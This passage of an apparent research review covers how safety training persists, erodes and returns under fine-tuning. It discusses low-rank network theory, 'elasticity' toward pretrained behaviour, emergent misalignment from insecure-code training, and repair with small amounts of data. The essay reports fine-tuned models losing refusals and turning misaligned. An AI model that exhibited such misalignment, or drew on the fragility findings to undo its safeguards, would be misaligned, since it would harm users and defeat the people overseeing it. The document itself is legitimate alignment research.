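To see why these six affect learning, we can follow n·m through one small step of gradient descent. Write s(nm) for the slope of the error with respect to n·m, and likewise for the other overlaps. The error depends on m through n·m and w·m, so the step moves m in proportion to −s(nm)n − s(wm)w. It depends on n through n·m and n·u, so the step moves n in proportion to −s(nm)m − s(nu)u. Adding the two effects gives, up to a constant factor,

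change in n·m = −s(nm)(|m|² + |n|²) − s(wm)(w·n) − s(nu)(u·m)

The slopes depend only on what the network does and what the task requires, but the quantities that multiply them are all hidden. The other visible overlaps follow the same pattern, so Ger and Barak write the full rule as

change in σ = −G∇L

where σ lists the four visible overlaps, ∇L lists the four slopes, and every nonzero entry of the matrix G comes from the hidden quantities.

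Suppose s(nu) = −1, meaning that the error would fall if n·u increased, and the other slopes are zero. The step then also raises n·m by 0.8 units if u·m is 0.8, or lowers it by 0.8 units if u·m is −0.8. Two networks that behave identically but have these opposite values of u·m would therefore change their feedback in opposite directions on the same training data. In Ger and Barak's experiment, the networks that diverged despite identical initial behavior differed in u·m and in the length of m, among other hidden quantities.

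### Training on task A, then B, then A again

To test whether the hidden quantities record past training, Ger and Barak trained a network on task A, then on task B, then on task A again. In both tasks, the output had to fade at a set rate after a brief input. Task A required n·m to be 0.8 and task B required 0.6. Each task fixed the product of n·u and w·m but not their individual values, so the network could return to task A with different weights.

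With plain gradient descent, all ten quantities returned to their earlier values. The main reason is that training with very small steps never changes the matrix

K = wwᵀ + nnᵀ − uuᵀ − mmᵀ

The product ba, the smallest possible LoRA update, follows a simpler version of this rule. A small step changes b in proportion to a, and a in proportion to b, so a² and b² change by the same amount and b² − a² stays constant. If a = 1 and b = 2 at first, the product is 2 and b² − a² is 3. If later training reduces the product to zero, a becomes 0 and b becomes √3. Training the product back up to 2 restores a = 1 and b = 2, so the final values don't show that the product was ever reduced.

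In the full network, K alone does not determine all six hidden quantities. The exact return also relied on a symmetry of the task, so it might not occur with other tasks.

The rule fails even in the small example when training is noisy. With a learning rate η and a slope s, each step multiplies b² − a² by 1 − η²s². Noisy training targets keep s fluctuating, so the difference keeps shrinking. If ηs is typically 0.01, the difference falls from 3 to about 1.1 over 10,000 steps while the product stays near 2. The sum a² + b², which sets how fast the product can change, falls from 5 to about 4.15, so the next change in behavior would start about 17 percent more slowly.

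This is the kind of drift that Ger and Barak saw with noisy targets. The Adam optimizer also breaks the rule.

The conservation rule does not hold in nonlinear networks. In these networks, u·m and the lengths of u and m affect how far the units saturate, so they become visible and only three quantities stay hidden. Those three retained information about a network's first task, but Ger and Barak did not test whether the network would relearn that task faster.

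Language models are nonlinear, and developers usually train them on noisy batches of data with optimizers similar to Adam, so training history probably leaves traces even in models with equal refusal rates. This is an inference from small recurrent networks with purely low-rank connections, and Ger and Barak did not test it on language models.

### Do aligned models drift back toward pretraining?

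Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behavior, a property they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a way of compressing text, since better predictions allow shorter codes. Suppose a model learns a large dataset, a small one and a third that is much smaller still. Their theorem implies that as the third grows, the model's compression of the small dataset worsens faster than its compression of the large one, roughly by the ratio of their sizes. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the model would lose its fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

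However, the theorem assumes that the model learns all three datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and usually leaves out the pretraining data. Because the theorem doesn't account for the order of training, it can't show whether a lost behavior leaves a trace.

In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues compared moving a model forward and backward through fine-tuning. They saved three successive checkpoints, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers (forward) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers (backward). The backward direction had a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. On safety data, the gap ranged from 0.3 to 17 percent. But the two directions used different target text, and the earlier checkpoints' answers may have been easier to predict.

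In the second experiment, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples were safer at first but less safe after the unsafe training. Safety initially dropped faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* builds on this account and argues that the training examples with the largest gradients contribute most to the reversion.

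In a later test, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) further fine-tuned post-trained models on about 728 million tokens of harmless conversations. Misalignment rates generally stayed at their post-training levels and did not drift back to those seen at the end of pretraining. Ji and colleagues had used data that directly opposed the earlier training, so the two sets of experiments are compatible. But their theorem is not limited to opposing data, and the later result suggests that the content of the new data matters more than the theorem allows.

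Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, applied the idea of reversion to emergent misalignment by comparing three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-trained model and one further trained on insecure code. The base and insecure-code models gave similar, relatively high probabilities to a harmful answer, while the instruction-trained model gave it a much lower probability. Giordani also measured activations along the direction from the base model to the instruction-trained one. The insecure-code model's activations matched the instruction-trained model's in early layers but moved back toward the base model's in deeper layers.

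A model can move back along one direction while changing in others, so this doesn't show that it returned to its pretrained state. Wang and colleagues misaligned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. It had scored only 7 percent for misalignment beforehand and had no trained refusals to lose, which is evidence against a simple return. However, the fine-tuning could have eroded its other post-training.

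Giordani's comparison of gradients is weaker evidence. Gradients from insecure code and from the same code labeled as educational often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, but only after Giordani subtracted their mean, which can make similar gradients look opposite. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. Nadaf's measurements at the first training step suggest that the part the gradients share is large.

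### Traces of safety training after refusals are gone

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) report the closest language-model counterpart to Ger and Barak's A–B–A test. They fully fine-tuned base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on safe answers, then on unsafe answers, then on the safe answers again. Each stage used 8,192 examples. They started the third stage from a checkpoint whose safety rate was within half a percentage point of the base model's.

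Models with more safety training in the first stage became safe again faster in the third, even though their starting safety rates matched. The same happened when the researchers trained models to write positive or negative film reviews, and when they misaligned models, repaired them and misaligned them again. Bad behavior that developers train away may therefore return faster than it first developed.

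The matched checkpoints were not identical in their outputs, however. Huang and colleagues measured how much probability Gemma gave to each token of the original safe answers. The table converts the results of one run from average log-probabilities to typical probabilities:

| Steps of initial safety training | Typical probability per token |
|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 25.3% |
| 128 | 31.6% |
| 256 | 33.2% |
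| 512 | 34.5% |
| 1,024 | 35.3% |

Two other runs showed the same pattern. The base model had not gone through the unsafe training, so some of the first increase could come from that stage. The rise from 31.6 to 35.3 percent is better evidence of a lasting trace, but the models with more safety training may have needed a different amount of unsafe training to reach the matching point.

This trace differs from Ger and Barak's hidden overlaps, which leave every output unchanged. Here, counting safe answers did not reveal the earlier training, but a finer behavioral test did. Evaluators could therefore look for leftover safety training by measuring the probability of refusals the model no longer gives, without fine-tuning a copy.

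Huang and colleagues explain the faster return with a theory of output probabilities. Let S be the probability of a safe answer. For one-token answers, and in the simplest version of the theory, a small step of fine-tuning changes S in proportion to

S(1 − S) × [D − S·C₊ + (1 − S)·C₋]

D measures how much more the training data resemble the model's safe answers than its unsafe ones. C₊ and C₋ are sums of squared probabilities that measure how narrow the safe and unsafe answers are, respectively. Earlier training can change which safe answers the model prefers, and this change can persist after S has returned to its old value. If earlier training makes the safe answers more like the new training data, D is larger and S rises faster.

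The formula also predicts that narrow safety training will be more fragile. C₊ is 1 if the model has a single refusal and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely ones. With S = 0.9 and C₋ = 0.1, the last two terms sum to −0.89 with one refusal and −0.08 with ten, so the pull away from safety is about 11 times as strong with one. In experiments, models trained on narrower sets of refusals did lose safety faster from the same starting rate, even when the later data were ordinary instructions. Developers could therefore make refusals more durable by varying their wording, whatever the rank of the update.

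The theory assumes that each training example's effect on others stays fairly stable during fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues could not measure the theory's main terms in a full-size model, so their experiments test only its qualitative predictions.

### How little training restores good behavior

Repairing an emergently misaligned model usually takes much less data than the fine-tuning that misaligned it. Wang and colleagues needed roughly 200 harmless examples to repair GPT-4o, about 3 percent of the 6,000 in the original insecure-code dataset, although misalignment may have appeared well before the model had seen all 6,000.

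The repair data don't have to match the data that caused the misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 12 datasets and then fine-tuned each resulting model on 12 sets of good answers, for 144 combinations. Misalignment was low after most repair sets, whichever dataset had caused it, and a summary of results for Llama and OLMo models showed the same pattern. If a repair had to reverse each harmful update, the choice of data should have mattered more. The good behavior was probably still available in the weights, and training on many kinds of ordinary answers could bring it back.

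The exact number of examples is less certain because of the effect of answer length that Rao and colleagues found. They also measured smaller gradients on safe answers than on harmful ones, which could mean the model needed less change to return to good behavior. But averaging the error over longer answers could also reduce the gradients, so this measurement may have the same problem.

Fast repair also doesn't prove that the original training survived. The models might learn good behavior quickly from any starting point, because pretraining already taught them how a helpful assistant writes. A fair test would compare them with a model that never had the original training but behaves the same when repair begins. Huang and colleagues come closer to this test by matching safety rates and varying the amount of earlier training.

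Experiments on speech models suggest a way to locate what remains of safety training after later training. *Lost but not erased* (2026) retrains models on a language they have forgotten and counts the steps they need to reach a set accuracy. To find which layers help a model relearn the language faster, it swaps groups of layers between models with and without early exposure to it. Researchers could run the same tests on models that have stopped refusing harmful requests after later training.

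### Whether these results need low-rank theory

A model without low-rank structure can also relearn a task faster. Suppose a linear model has two weights, both starting at zero. Task A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0) and also for (0, 1), so training sets both weights to 1. Task B requires an output of 0 for (1, 0) and doesn't use the other input, so training on it resets only the first weight. On the input (1, 0), the model now behaves as if it had never learned task A, but the second weight is still 1, so half of what it learned remains. Earlier work derived this kind of leftover for linear models, and Huang and colleagues link their results to it.

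Hidden differences in learning speed don't require low rank either, since any network that multiplies two trained matrices can have them. Low-rank theory adds a short list of the quantities that matter. A linear network with one input, one output and rank r has (2r + 2)(2r + 3)/2 of these quantities, visible and hidden, regardless of how many units it has. That is 10 at rank one, 21 at rank two and 595 at rank 16. The list covers only networks without a full-rank base matrix, so it would be incomplete for a fine-tuned language model.

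The language-model results therefore support the idea that later training can cover earlier training, but they don't favor low-rank theory over other explanations. A more specific test would compare a safety adapter with a copy in which B is four times as large and A is a quarter as large. The product BA is the same, so both models would give exactly the same answers. Researchers could then fine-tune both adapters on the same harmful data and measure how quickly refusals disappear. If Ger and Barak's equations also hold with a pretrained base matrix, the hidden overlaps measured before fine-tuning should predict how much the two rates differ.
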